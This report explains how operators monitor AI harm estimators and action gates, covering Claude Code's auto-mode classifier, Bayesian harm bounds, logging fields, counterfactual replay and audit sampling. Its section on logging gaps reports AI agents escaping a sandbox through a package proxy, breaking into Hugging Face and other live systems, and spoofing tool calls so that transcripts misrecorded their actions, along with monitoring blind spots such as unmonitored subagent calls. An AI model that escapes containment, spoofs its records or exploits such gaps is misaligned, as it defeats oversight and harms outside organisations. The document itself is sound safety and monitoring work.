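# Early warnings of failing harm estimates in deployed AI systems: near misses, repeated interventions and drift

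## How a system estimates harm before acting, and why a failing estimate is hard to see

Some AI systems estimate how harmful an action would be before they carry it out. For example, a coding agent may propose deleting a branch of a shared repository, or a household robot may propose leaving the kitchen while the stove is on. A separate component, the harm estimator, assigns the proposed action a probability of causing harm or a harm score. A rule, called the gate, then determines whether the action goes ahead based on that number. Estimates that were good at launch can get worse as users, attackers and the underlying models change. Because harm is usually rare and often discovered late, operators look in their logs for earlier signs that the estimates are getting worse.

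### The decision loop

In each pass through the loop, the system proposes an action, the harm estimator scores it, and the gate compares the score with a threshold, then either lets the action run or intervenes. An intervention is either an abstention (the system does nothing, refuses or stops) or a substitution (a different action, answer or model replaces the proposed one).

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a loop of this kind in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the user's project go unchecked. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a language model classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It does not see the agent's own prose, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict and is biased towards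 blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. If it finds one, the result is a substitution. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the human, which is an abstention. The wording of the classifier's instructions, rather than a number, sets the threshold for blocking, so a change of wording can move it.

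*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from past runs how likely an agent is to stay safe from its current state, and intervenes when this probability drops too low. In tests with simulated household agents, prompting the agent again for a different plan cut unsafe behaviour by about 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it completed without the monitor. The strictest halting rule cut unsafe behaviour by about 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with re-prompting.

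### A gate that bounds the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version of the gate. Nobody knows the true probability that an action causes harm, but a system can have a set of theories about the world, each with a posterior weight (its plausibility given the data so far) and its own prediction of harm. Averaging the predictions is risky because the correct theory may be in the minority. Using the highest prediction of harm is safe but would block nearly every action. The paper's gate is a compromise that uses only the predictions of theories that remain plausible.

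The system ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory it kept, and rejects the action if this estimate exceeds a threshold C. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate stays at or above the true probability of harm at every time step. The proof assumes that the true theory is in the set and has a prior weight above zero. It holds even if the data do not come from a fixed distribution, which matters because an agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

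They tested the gate on an "exploding bandit", a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten binary features, and a hidden set of weights determines its average payout. If a single payout exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms that pay best are also the dangerous ones. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 episodes per setting.

With α close to 0, many theories remained under consideration, and the gate overestimated harm and rejected almost every action. Few episodes ended in an explosion, but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the gate rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Even at high α, the estimate exceeded the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but these overestimates came from the less dangerous actions. For actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, the estimate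 was usually too low. An operator who checked only whether the estimates were cautious overall would have missed that the gate was allowing the more dangerous actions.

The experiment also included a gate that used the true theory. At C = 0.1, even this gate often let the machine explode, because 25 pulls at a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A bad harm record is therefore not enough to show that the estimator is at fault, because the threshold may be too loose for the number of actions it governs.

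### Harm compared with doing nothing

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) measure harm relative to abstaining. Unlike a fixed ceiling on the probability of harm, this accounts for what would happen if the system withheld its answer. Their system predicts the probability of a specified harmful event twice, first assuming that it releases an answer and then assuming that it withholds the answer. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtracts the second from the first. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by at least a threshold α, the system withholds it.

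Because the gate measures increases in risk on a log-odds scale, it is stricter when the probability of harm is low than when the situation is already dangerous. An action that raises the probability from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7, while one that raises it from 40% to 41% adds about 0.04. The paper also sets a separate limit for a whole deployment, because many small increases can each pass the gate and still add up.

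The measure is based on the assumption, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, that abstaining is the cautious option. Where abstaining carries risk, they say, the threshold needs a separate analysis and the agent needs a conservative default action to fall back on. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If it has already gone to the front porch to fetch a parcel, a gate that only stops it there leaves the pot boiling, so this abstention should not be counted as a harm avoided. The safe response is to go back, switch the stove off remotely or call for help.

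The 2026 paper's safety argument concerns systems that pursue hidden goals of their own. It doesn't cover harm from unintentional mistakes, such as those caused by too little data or computing power. Ordinary harm estimators make mistakes of this kind, so operators still need to look for them despite the paper's proofs.

### Three ways an estimator degrades

An estimator can lose its calibration, which means its estimated probabilities of harm no longer match how often harm occurs. If it is calibrated, one in ten actions with an estimate of 10% should turn out harmful. Suppose the gate blocks actions at 10%, and a change in the traffic makes every estimate half what it should be. An action with a true probability of 15% now scores 7.5% and passes. The scores are still in the same order, so once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix by lowering the threshold to 5% or refitting the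 scores to new labels.

A loss of ranking is worse because if the estimator scores many harmful actions below harmless ones, no threshold separates the two groups. Lowering the threshold to catch more harmful actions then blocks more harmless ones too. This can happen in guard models, the language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on variants of a request for credit card details. The phrase itself largely determined the verdict, and moving it within the sentence could reverse the decision. These few illustrative prompts don't establish how often this happens, but they show that a score can follow a surface feature of the text instead of the danger.

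Calibration and ranking can fail separately. On Lek and colleagues' benchmarks, their own guard had an expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) of 0.0875, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, but its average on a ranking measure was only close to the best. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained external models to predict whether a guardrail's decision was correct, then tested them on datasets absent from the training. The predictions could still separate likely errors from likely correct decisions even where the stated probabilities had become unreliable. These probabilities were of correctness, not harm, so the result applies to harm estimates only by analogy, but it shows that a good ranking score doesn't guarantee a reliable threshold.

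The third kind of failure involves harms that the estimator's training never covered. In the Bayesian gate, this happens when the true theory is missing from the set, and the guarantee no longer holds. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) is the nearest practical test. It studied agents that operate a desktop computer, keeping the user's instructions harmless and changing only the surroundings. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the browser now also holds other history that the agent should preserve. If the agent deletes everything, it completes the task but also destroys the other history.

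The best guardrail in that study classified 79.9% of proposed actions correctly, with an average score of 0.80 out of 1 across the three labels (allowed, unrelated and unsafe). On actions from the altered environments, no guardrail scored above 0.48. The best guardrail classified every action from ordinary tasks correctly, but all 49 of those actions were harmless, so a model that approved everything would have done as well. In full runs of 45 altered tasks, adding this guardrail reduced unsafe completions from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%).

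Unfamiliar harm is the hardest of these failures to monitor, because the estimator may give an ordinary low score to an action whose danger it does not detect, and the log then records a routine approval. Slipping calibration is easier to notice because it shifts the scores and often the number of interventions.

### An example week

Suppose a system proposes 1,000,000 actions in one week, and 1,000 of them are harmful.

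| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the gate | 950 | 9,050 | 10,000 |
| Allowed by the gate | 50 | 989,950 | 990,000 |
| Proposed | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The gate blocks 95% of harmful actions (its recall). Only 9.5% of its interventions stop a harmful action, which is normal when harm is this rare. The gate wrongly allows the other 50 harmful actions. Of these, 45 are near misses, in which a later safeguard or chance prevents any loss, and 5 cause harm.

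The operator's log contains little beyond the right-hand column. Faulkner and colleagues call this an observability gap. The operator sees what the guardrail decides but cannot tell directly whether the decision was correct. The gap is wider for blocked actions, because they never ran and so left no outcome to inspect.

Later safeguards widen the gap further. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe how developers layer protections so that one can stop what another lets through, and add that how well current measures prevent harm is often uncertain. In the example week, the later layers, with some luck, keep nine out of ten of the gate's misses from causing harm, so the gate can deteriorate a good deal before anyone gets hurt.

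Suppose recall falls from 95% to 80%. The gate now blocks 800 harmful actions and lets 200 through, four times as many as before. If nine in ten of those still happen to cause no harm, there will be 180 near misses and 20 harms that week. Total interventions drop from 10,000 to 9,850. In most services, that 1.5% change would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, so a dashboard that shows only how often the gate intervenes would not reveal the problem.

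### Why counting harm is too slow

At a million actions a week, a rise from 5 harms to 20 would stand out, provided someone recorded them. An operator with a hundredth of that traffic has 10,000 proposed actions a week, 10 of them harmful. At 95% recall, this operator expects 0.05 harms a week, or one every 20 weeks. At 80% recall, it expects 0.2 a week, or one every 5 weeks.

The fall in recall can go unnoticed for more than five weeks. If harms occur independently of one another, there is a 37% chance that none occurs in the first five weeks after the fall. A single harm would not be conclusive either, because a healthy gate produces at least one in about 22% of five-week periods. The operator could wait for two harms within five weeks, which a healthy gate produces less than 3% of the time, but the degraded gate produces them in only about a quarter of such periods.

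Even a record with no observed harm can be used to estimate an upper limit on the harm rate. If each action causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent actions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with seeing no harm at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the result is close to 3/n, an approximation medical statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where a trial may finish without any cases of the side effect being studied.

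The small operator's system takes 150,000 actions in fifteen weeks. If none causes harm, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/150,000, or 2 harms per 100,000 actions. This is the degraded gate's rate, so the operator needs fifteen weeks without harm to rule out the fall in recall. A healthy gate has only a 47% chance of going that long without harm. To show that the rate is no higher than the healthy one, 1 in 200,000, the operator would need 600,000 actions without harm, which would take 60 weeks. Even a healthy gate has only about a 5% chance of such a run.

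The calculation also assumes a constant rate of harm, which is the assumption in doubt. If the estimator got worse in week ten, the nine quiet weeks before that are evidence only about how it performed earlier. The calculation also assumes that every harm is detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns against reading "zero events detected" as proof of safety and asks how thorough the search was and how long it lasted. Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out a related problem: as long as recording works, no data can distinguish a theory that predicts harm from one that predicts *recorded* harm. Once recording fails, the data favour the second theory, and an estimator that learns from the log learns to predict only recorded harm.

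Even a large developer has few real harmful actions to test on. To measure what auto mode misses, Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions that its agent had attempted in real sessions. The full classifier let 17% of them through, while it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 0.4% figure is fairly precise, but with only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The miss rate could therefore double, and a second sample of that size would not reliably show the change.

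Planting dangerous actions gives larger samples. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. Such a test measures recall only on the commands that somebody thought to plant. The testers' result also suggests that an operator should not rely on people who approve prompts all day to notice when a classifier is getting worse.

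### Leading and lagging indicators

A count of past harm measures what matters, but it is a lagging indicator because it changes only after the damage. A leading indicator changes before harm does. To be useful, it should also draw on events common enough to show a change within days or weeks. Deployment logs contain three kinds of possible leading indicators, which detect problems at different points in the loop.

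A near miss occurs when the gate wrongly allows an action that could have caused harm but didn't. In the example week, there are nine near misses for every harm. When recall falls to 80%, the small operator's near misses rise from about one every two weeks to nearly two a week, but the operator will notice the rise only if someone finds them.

The gate produces repeated abstentions and substitutions. Their total barely changed in the example, so it is more useful to look for patterns, such as the same user, task or tool repeatedly triggering the gate, or an agent trying variants until one passes. Anthropic's limits of three and twenty blocks act on this kind of pattern within a single session.

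Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how those data relate to harm. Changes in the incoming data are potentially the earliest warning, because an operator can look for them before anything has gone wrong. Much drift is harmless, though, such as when a new customer or a school holiday changes the traffic without changing the risk. The operator needs to find harmful shift, which is drift that raises the system's error or risk, but the incoming data alone may not be enough to distinguish it from harmless drift.

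## What to record, and how to recover the outcomes that blocked actions hide

An operator can compute these indicators only if the system stored the right facts when it made each decision. The hardest facts to obtain are the outcomes of blocked actions.

### The fields and the questions they answer

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The proposed action in full, with the input the estimator received | What exactly did the gate block or allow, and can a reviewer judge it again? |
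| The harm estimate, unrounded | How close was the action to the threshold? |
| The threshold and the verdict | Would a different threshold have changed the decision? |
| Versions of the agent's model, the estimator and the gate | Did the traffic change, or did the operator change the system? |
| What replaced the action, if anything | Was this an abstention or a substitution, and was the replacement safe? |
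| Episode, step number and link to earlier attempts | Is this a new proposal or a retry of a refused one? |
| Later outcome, with the date and method of the check | Did harm follow, and did anyone look? |
| Step and time of any harm | Did the harm come before or after the intervention? |
| Probability of selection for review | How many unreviewed entries does a reviewed one stand for? |

Recording the unrounded estimate matters because a loss of calibration can be hard to detect from verdicts alone. If every estimate falls to half its proper value, the number of blocks may drop only modestly, but the whole distribution of logged estimates will visibly shift.

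The version fields need to cover more than the model's name. In Anthropic's auto mode, for example, they should also cover the classifier's instructions. If someone edits those instructions without changing the version number, a later jump in interventions looks like a change in the users.

The outcome field needs at least three values: harm, no harm found when checked, and not checked. If the field stays empty until someone reports a problem, an unchecked action looks the same as a safe one. The date of the check matters too, because a lost backup may go unnoticed until someone needs it months later.

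Linking each retry to the original attempt prevents double counting. Suppose the gate refuses a command, and the agent rephrases it four times and is refused each time. Without the links, the log contains five separate blocked actions, and an auditor who judges them harmful will count five prevented harms when there was at most one.

Storing all this for every action is expensive. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that a bank could not practically log every model call, reasoning step and tool call of the agents that handle its new clients. They recommend monitoring high-stakes deployments more heavily and point to network security, where operators reduce the volume of data by recording, for example, one packet in 1,000.

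This kind of uniform sampling works badly when harm is rare. In the example week, it would keep about 990 of the allowed actions, with a 95% chance that none of the 50 wrongly allowed ones was among them. It is better to keep a short record of every decision (action, estimate, verdict, versions) and save full traces only for interventions and for allowed actions that scored close to the threshold. Full traces also contain users' data, so Srikumar and Nguyen want the log format to specify what the operator stores, who can see it and for how long.

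### Activity that the log misses or misreports

A log covers only traffic that passes through the monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects recent examples of gaps. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found that it did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code and missed all calls by subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts. Changing a single environment variable (a setting on the machine) also made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored.

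In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running on that evaluation, although OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to such evaluations.

A small unmonitored share of traffic is reassuring only if harmful actions are no more common there than elsewhere. In the example week, 0.1% of traffic would be 1,000 actions. If no gate checked them and 5% were harmful, they would add 50 harmful actions to the 50 that already ran, and none of the added ones would appear in the log.

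Records can also be incomplete or false. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done in the Hugging Face attack. As Charnock and colleagues report, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because their containers (the isolated environments they ran in) had reset or their runs had ended early. The agents had also learned to spoof tool calls, so the recorded commands and outputs no longer matched what they had done. Spoofing affected roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when they happened.

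An operator can look for gaps in the log by comparing it with a count from an independent source, such as the cloud provider's bill or the records of the server that executes the tool calls. Logging on that server also makes spoofing harder, because the server records the command it ran rather than the agent's account of the command. Charnock and colleagues suggest sending agent traffic through the live monitoring system to see whether the monitors detect it. An operator should do these checks before any statistical correction, because reweighting cannot recover an action that was never logged.

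### Replaying a log under a different gate

Even a complete and accurate log can't record what a blocked action would have caused. If the gate stops an agent from deleting a directory, the operator may never learn whether the directory was empty or held the only copy of a customer's data. When the gate allows an action, the log records what the action caused, but not what the agent would have done after a refusal.

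Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out how much an existing log can establish about a gate that has never run. They start from a log in which the gate let every action through. For each episode (one run of the agent on one task), they apply the proposed gate to the recorded scores, step by step, until its decision first differs from the logged one. Each episode then falls into one of three cases:

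- **Agree.** The new gate never makes a different decision, so the logged outcome stands.
- **Stop.** The new gate would have ended the episode. Any harm before that point stands, and the operator has to declare what happens after a stop, for example that no further harm follows.
- **Continue.** The new gate would have refused an action and let the agent try something else. What the agent would have done next is not in the log.

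The probability of harm under the new gate is the sum of the contributions from the three cases. If the log has the right fields, we can use it and the declared value for stops to calculate all of this sum except the contribution from the episodes that continue.

Their toy episode has four actions with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate that stops the agent at any score above 0.94 would end this episode at the third action. If the log records only that harm occurred, nobody can tell whether the stop would have helped. It would have come too late for harm at the second action, but would have prevented harm at the fourth. If the gate instead let the agent retry, the logs couldn't show what the agent would do next, because no logged episode contains a refusal.

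Recording the step at which each harm occurred let Zhao and colleagues certify a much lower ceiling on harm. They logged 300 episodes of a coding agent that worked through a command line in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. From these logs, they could certify with 95% confidence that a stopping gate would keep the share of harmful episodes to 6.4% or less. When they left out the step of each harm, the lowest ceiling they could certify was 15.9%. In a replication with 1,000 episodes, the ceilings were 5.1% with the step and 11.1% without it. Logging more episodes reduces sampling error but doesn't show the order of events within an episode.

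In a second environment, a simulated airline booking service, the researchers recovered the missing times by running the logged calls again. This reproduced the booking database at each step and showed when each violation occurred. Operators may be able to do the same when actions have reproducible effects, but when actions reach outside systems, operators need to record the time of harm as it happens.

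#### Two gates that the log could not decide

Many real gates let the agent try again, as auto mode does. Zhao and colleagues tested two retry gates on a log of 7,200 episodes. The looser gate would have intervened in 14% of them and the stricter one in 41%. A gate passed, under a rule set in advance, only if the 95% confidence bounds put harm at 25% of episodes at most and task success at 37% at least.

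Based on the log alone, the share of harmful episodes could be anywhere from 24.4% to 34.5% under the looser gate, and from 10.0% to 45.1% under the stricter one. The lower figures apply if no agent causes harm after a refusal, and the upper figures apply if every agent does. Both ranges include 25%, so the log was not enough to tell whether the share was above or below 25% under either gate.

The researchers had saved the state of the sandbox before every high-scoring action. They restored each affected episode to the point just before its first block, refused the action and let the agent continue. From these 3,961 reruns, they estimated harm at 27.9% for the looser gate and 15.8% for the stricter one, compared with 28.8% and 16.5% in live tests. The rule rejected the looser gate and approved the stricter one on both sets of results. Given the existing log, the reruns took 15% of the agent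 calls used by the full live tests. They also took about half as many calls as a smaller live test that the researchers sized afterwards to reach the same decisions reliably.

Simpler methods did worse. Counting every refusal as a stop gave an estimate of 24.5% harm under the looser gate, low enough that the gate would have wrongly passed. Removing the blocked actions and leaving the rest of each episode as logged led to the right decisions but overestimated harm by more than two percentage points for both gates. An operator with no saved states has to choose between estimates like these and a range that may be too wide to use.

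Saving the state before every action would take a lot of storage, and a gate with an adjustable threshold doesn't require it. Whatever the threshold, the first action the gate blocks in an episode must score higher than all earlier ones, so only the states before such actions need saving. In the toy episode, an operator considering thresholds of 0.5 and above would need to save only the state before the third action.

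#### What the replay assumes

The method assumes that only the gate changes and that the model, tools and users stay the same. When Zhao and colleagues tried a new model on 99 logged episodes, it reproduced none of them, so the replay gave no evidence about the effect of changing the model. Each rule, old or new, must also give the same decision whenever it receives the same recorded input.

The agent must not know about the new gate in advance. A stopping gate ended 181 of 400 episodes when the researchers announced it in the agent's prompt, 7 percentage points more than when they didn't. Reruns also require the restored environment to behave like the live one, but the researchers' checks compared only the files.

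We cannot confirm the harm value declared for a stop from any log. In the replication, the stopping gate would have ended 372 of 1,000 episodes before any harm, and the researchers counted no later harm for them. If a fraction p of these episodes went on to cause harm, the total harm rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% × p, which exceeds 10% once p is above about 16%. Zero would be the wrong value for the household robot stopped on the porch, because the pot left boiling could still cause harm.

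Most operators also have a log from a gate that already blocks some actions. They can replay a stricter stopping gate on it, but not a looser one, because the log lacks the outcomes of blocked actions that a looser gate would allow. The evidence comes from one family of openly available models in two test environments, with agents that were not trying to evade oversight, so it supports the logging requirements better than the exact error margins.

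### When a warning changes the outcome

Clinical risk models have a similar problem. If a model predicts a complication and the doctor prevents it by treating the patient, the prediction looks like a false alarm. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines an obvious remedy, monitoring only the untreated patients, whose outcomes the warning did not alter.

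This biases overall measures such as the error rate, because doctors tend to treat patients with high predictions and leave low-risk ones untreated. Measured performance can then change just because doctors trust the model more. Judging a harm estimator by the allowed actions alone is the same mistake. In the example week, 99.995% of allowed actions are harmless, and after recall falls to 80% the figure is still 99.98%.

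Feng and colleagues instead compare patients who received the same prediction. Among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30%, for instance, do about 30% develop the complication, and has that share changed? They prove that data from untreated patients can support valid monitoring of this kind under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same prediction, the doctor's decision to treat is unrelated to how the patient would have fared without treatment.
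- Doctors may use information that the model lacks, so untreated patients can be healthier than their predictions suggest, but this difference stays constant over time at each level of predicted risk. It then cancels out when the operator compares one period with another.

Their procedure adapts the CUSUM chart, a running total of deviations that triggers an alarm when it grows too large. For an ordinary logistic model, the total at patient t is

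C(t) = max over s ≤ t of ‖ Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ ‖, summed over untreated patients i = s, …, t,

where yᵢ is 1 if the complication occurred and 0 if not, pᵢ is the probability expected from earlier data, and zᵢ holds the predictors, such as the model's own risk estimate. Taking the maximum over all starting points s allows for the fact that nobody knows when the deterioration began. To set the alarm limit, the procedure simulates outcomes for the same sequence of patients as if nothing had changed. The limit therefore adjusts when the mix of untreated patients changes.

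Feng and colleagues tried this on 2,434 past surgery records from a San Francisco hospital. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after an operation, counted patients who had received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated, and ran the monitoring as if the model had been in use from December 2019. With the probability of a false alarm set at 20%, the chart began to rise in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the department had changed how it gave the drugs, so a real deterioration is plausible. But the true date of any change is unknown, and they assumed the first of the two conditions without testing it.

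For an AI gate with a fixed threshold, the method can check calibration only below the threshold, because no action above it runs. The operator needs another source of labels for the blocked actions. A less extreme version of this problem appeared in simulations where doctors treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50%. Detection took much longer if the deterioration was concentrated in high-risk patients, because few of them remained untreated.

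### Auditing the blocked actions

Human reviewers are the usual source. They read a random sample of the blocked actions and judge whether each would have caused harm. Suppose they label 500 of the 10,000 blocked actions in the example week. On average, 9.5% will be harmful, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.095 × 0.905 / 500) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

After recall falls to 80%, the gate blocks 800 harmful actions out of 9,850, or 8.1%. That is well inside the margin. The number of labels needed in each week to distinguish two shares p₁ and p₂ is approximately

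n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For these two shares, n is about 6,600, or two thirds of everything the gate blocks.

The share changes so little because 9,050 harmless blocks dominate the total in both weeks. It can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a new tool that triggers many harmless blocks. The audit is still useful for estimating how many harmful actions the gate stops (950, give or take 260), which the operator needs to estimate recall.

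### Auditing the allowed actions

The gate's misses are among the 990,000 allowed actions, but a random sample will rarely find one. A sample of 1,000 contains 0.05 harmful actions on average, so about 95% of such samples contain none. The operator can do better by sampling high-scoring actions more often and correcting for it afterwards. The estimated number of harmful actions is

Ĥ = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the labelled actions,

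where yᵢ is 1 if the reviewer labels action i harmful and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability with which the operator selected that action. An action with a one-in-five chance of selection stands for five actions.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of weight to correct for treatment decisions, dividing by the probability that the patient received the treatment they did. With ordinary clinical data, researchers have to estimate that probability under assumptions nobody can verify. An operator who draws an audit sample sets the probabilities, and so knows them exactly if the log stores them.

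Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring allowed actions contain 40 of the week's 50 misses. Reviewers label 2,000 of them, so π = 0.2. They find about 8 harmful actions, which gives an estimate of 40, give or take about 25. After recall falls to 80%, there are 200 misses a week. If four fifths of these are still in the high-scoring group, the reviewers find about 32, which gives an estimate of 160, give or take about 50. The two ranges do not overlap, so reviewers can detect the change with 2,000 labels a week, while detecting it among the blocked actions would take 6,600 a week.

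Combining the two audits gives an estimated recall of 950 / (950 + 40), or 96%, in the healthy week and 800 / (800 + 160), or 83%, in the degraded week. Both estimates are slightly too high because they leave out misses with low scores.

The estimate is still weakest for those low-scoring misses. If reviewers also label 1,000 of the other 980,000 allowed actions, they'll almost always find no harm, but a single harmful action would add 980 to the estimate. The formula is therefore misleading in nearly any single week, even though it is right on average over many weeks, so the operator should report the two groups separately. By the rule of three, finding no harm among 1,000 labels shows only that the low-scoring group probably contains fewer than about 2,940 harmful actions.

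If the estimator starts missing an unfamiliar kind of harm, all 150 additional misses could have ordinary low scores. The 1,000 labelled actions would then still have about an 85% chance of including none of them. Selecting part of the sample on grounds other than the score therefore helps, for example by drawing from newly added tools or from actions that a differently built estimator rates as dangerous. The weighting still works as long as every action has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

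### Reviewer error

When harm is rare, small labelling errors can make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless actions as harmful. Among the 2,000 high-scoring allowed actions, they'll report about 20 false cases alongside the 8 real ones. This raises the estimate from 40 to 140, close to the figure for a gate whose recall has fallen to 80%. Among the 1,000 low-scoring actions, the same error rate produces about 10 false cases and an estimate of 9,800 harmful actions.

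A second, independent review of every action labelled harmful removes most of these errors and takes little work, since there are only a few dozen actions to check. It doesn't catch harmful actions that the first reviewer labelled safe. To estimate how often reviewers miss harm, the operator can add known harmful actions to the review queue and count how many they find. If reviewers miss the same fraction of harmful actions among blocked and allowed actions, estimated recall hardly changes, because both counts shrink by the same proportion.

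Reviewers who can see the gate's verdict and tend to agree with it will confirm too many blocks and overlook too many misses, which makes recall look better than it is. The review screen should therefore hide both the verdict and the score. Reviewers' standards can also change over time, so it helps to have them relabel the same set of old cases at intervals. If those labels change, the reviewers have drifted, whether or not the estimator has.

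Workload makes all of this harder. Srikumar and Nguyen note that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of these analysts experience burnout. They add that judging an agent's decision takes knowledge of the field as well as skill in sorting alerts. A reviewer who doesn't know how a bank approves clients can't reliably say whether a blocked approval would have done damage.

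### Letting risky actions run

The operator could observe what blocked actions cause by letting a random few of them run. In the example week, releasing 1% of the blocked actions would let through 100, of which 9 or 10 would be harmful. If later safeguards and chance still prevent nine in ten losses, this would add about one harm a week to the existing five. The estimated share of blocked actions that are harmful would have a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points, which is far too wide to detect the fall in recall.

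That trade is hard to justify, especially when the loss would fall on people who never agreed to the experiment. For clinical models, Feng and colleagues (2022) mention withholding the recommendation from randomly chosen patients where this is ethical, but a doctor still looks after those patients. Randomisation also doesn't always speed up detection. In simulations of a model that predicts hospital readmission, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that randomisation helped when the deterioration affected the treatment doctors chose less often, but slowed detection when the deterioration affected the more common treatment. Random release is easiest to defend for actions just above the threshold whose effects are small, reversible and confined to the operator's own systems.

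A sandbox avoids most of this problem, because the blocked action runs in a copy of the environment. The copy has to include whatever earlier actions left behind. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a second agent took over a first agent's workspace and caused harm in 11.5% of runs. The rate was almost the same when the second agent started from a saved copy of that workspace, but it was 17.8% when the agent started in a clean one.

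The sandbox also has to contain the actions run in it. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped theirs through a vulnerable package proxy, a service that fetches software for the sandbox. Charnock and colleagues also describe cybersecurity tests at Anthropic in which machines had internet access by mistake, and the models broke into the live systems of three organisations. Before running actions that a gate has flagged as dangerous, an operator should check that the copy has no route to the internet and no working credentials. A sandbox can't reproduce some actions, such as a message whose effect depends on how its recipient reacts, and for these the reviewers' judgement remains the main evidence.

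## Defining and counting near misses

In the example week, the gate allows 50 harmful actions, and 45 of them cause no loss. An operator who counts those 45 and the harmful actions that the gate blocked would report 995 near misses, and one who counts every block would report more than 10,000. Definitions used elsewhere would support more than one of these counts, so a near-miss figure means little until we know which events it includes.

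### The definitions in use

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration describes a near miss at work as an event that injured nobody and damaged nothing, but easily could have if the timing or position had been slightly different. Aviation separates accidents, which involve death, serious injury or major damage, from incidents, which affect or could affect safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration also defines a near collision in the air as one where two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other or a crew member reports a collision hazard. A measured distance is easier to apply consistently than a judgement about what might have happened.

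Hospitals distinguish near misses from no-harm incidents, and the distinction is useful for AI systems too. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) builds on the categories of the World Health Organization and a US health agency, which separate near misses, no-harm incidents and harmful incidents. The hospital also records whether the event reached the patient. If a nurse notices the wrong drug before giving it, a safeguard has worked and the event is a near miss. If the patient takes the drug and by luck suffers no ill effects, it is a no-harm incident.

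Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, separates AI incidents, which involve actual harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. A hazard can be a dangerous condition as well as an event, so the term is broader than "near miss". The European Union's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity uses "near miss" in a sense closer to the everyday meaning, for events that could have compromised data or services but were prevented or did not materialise.

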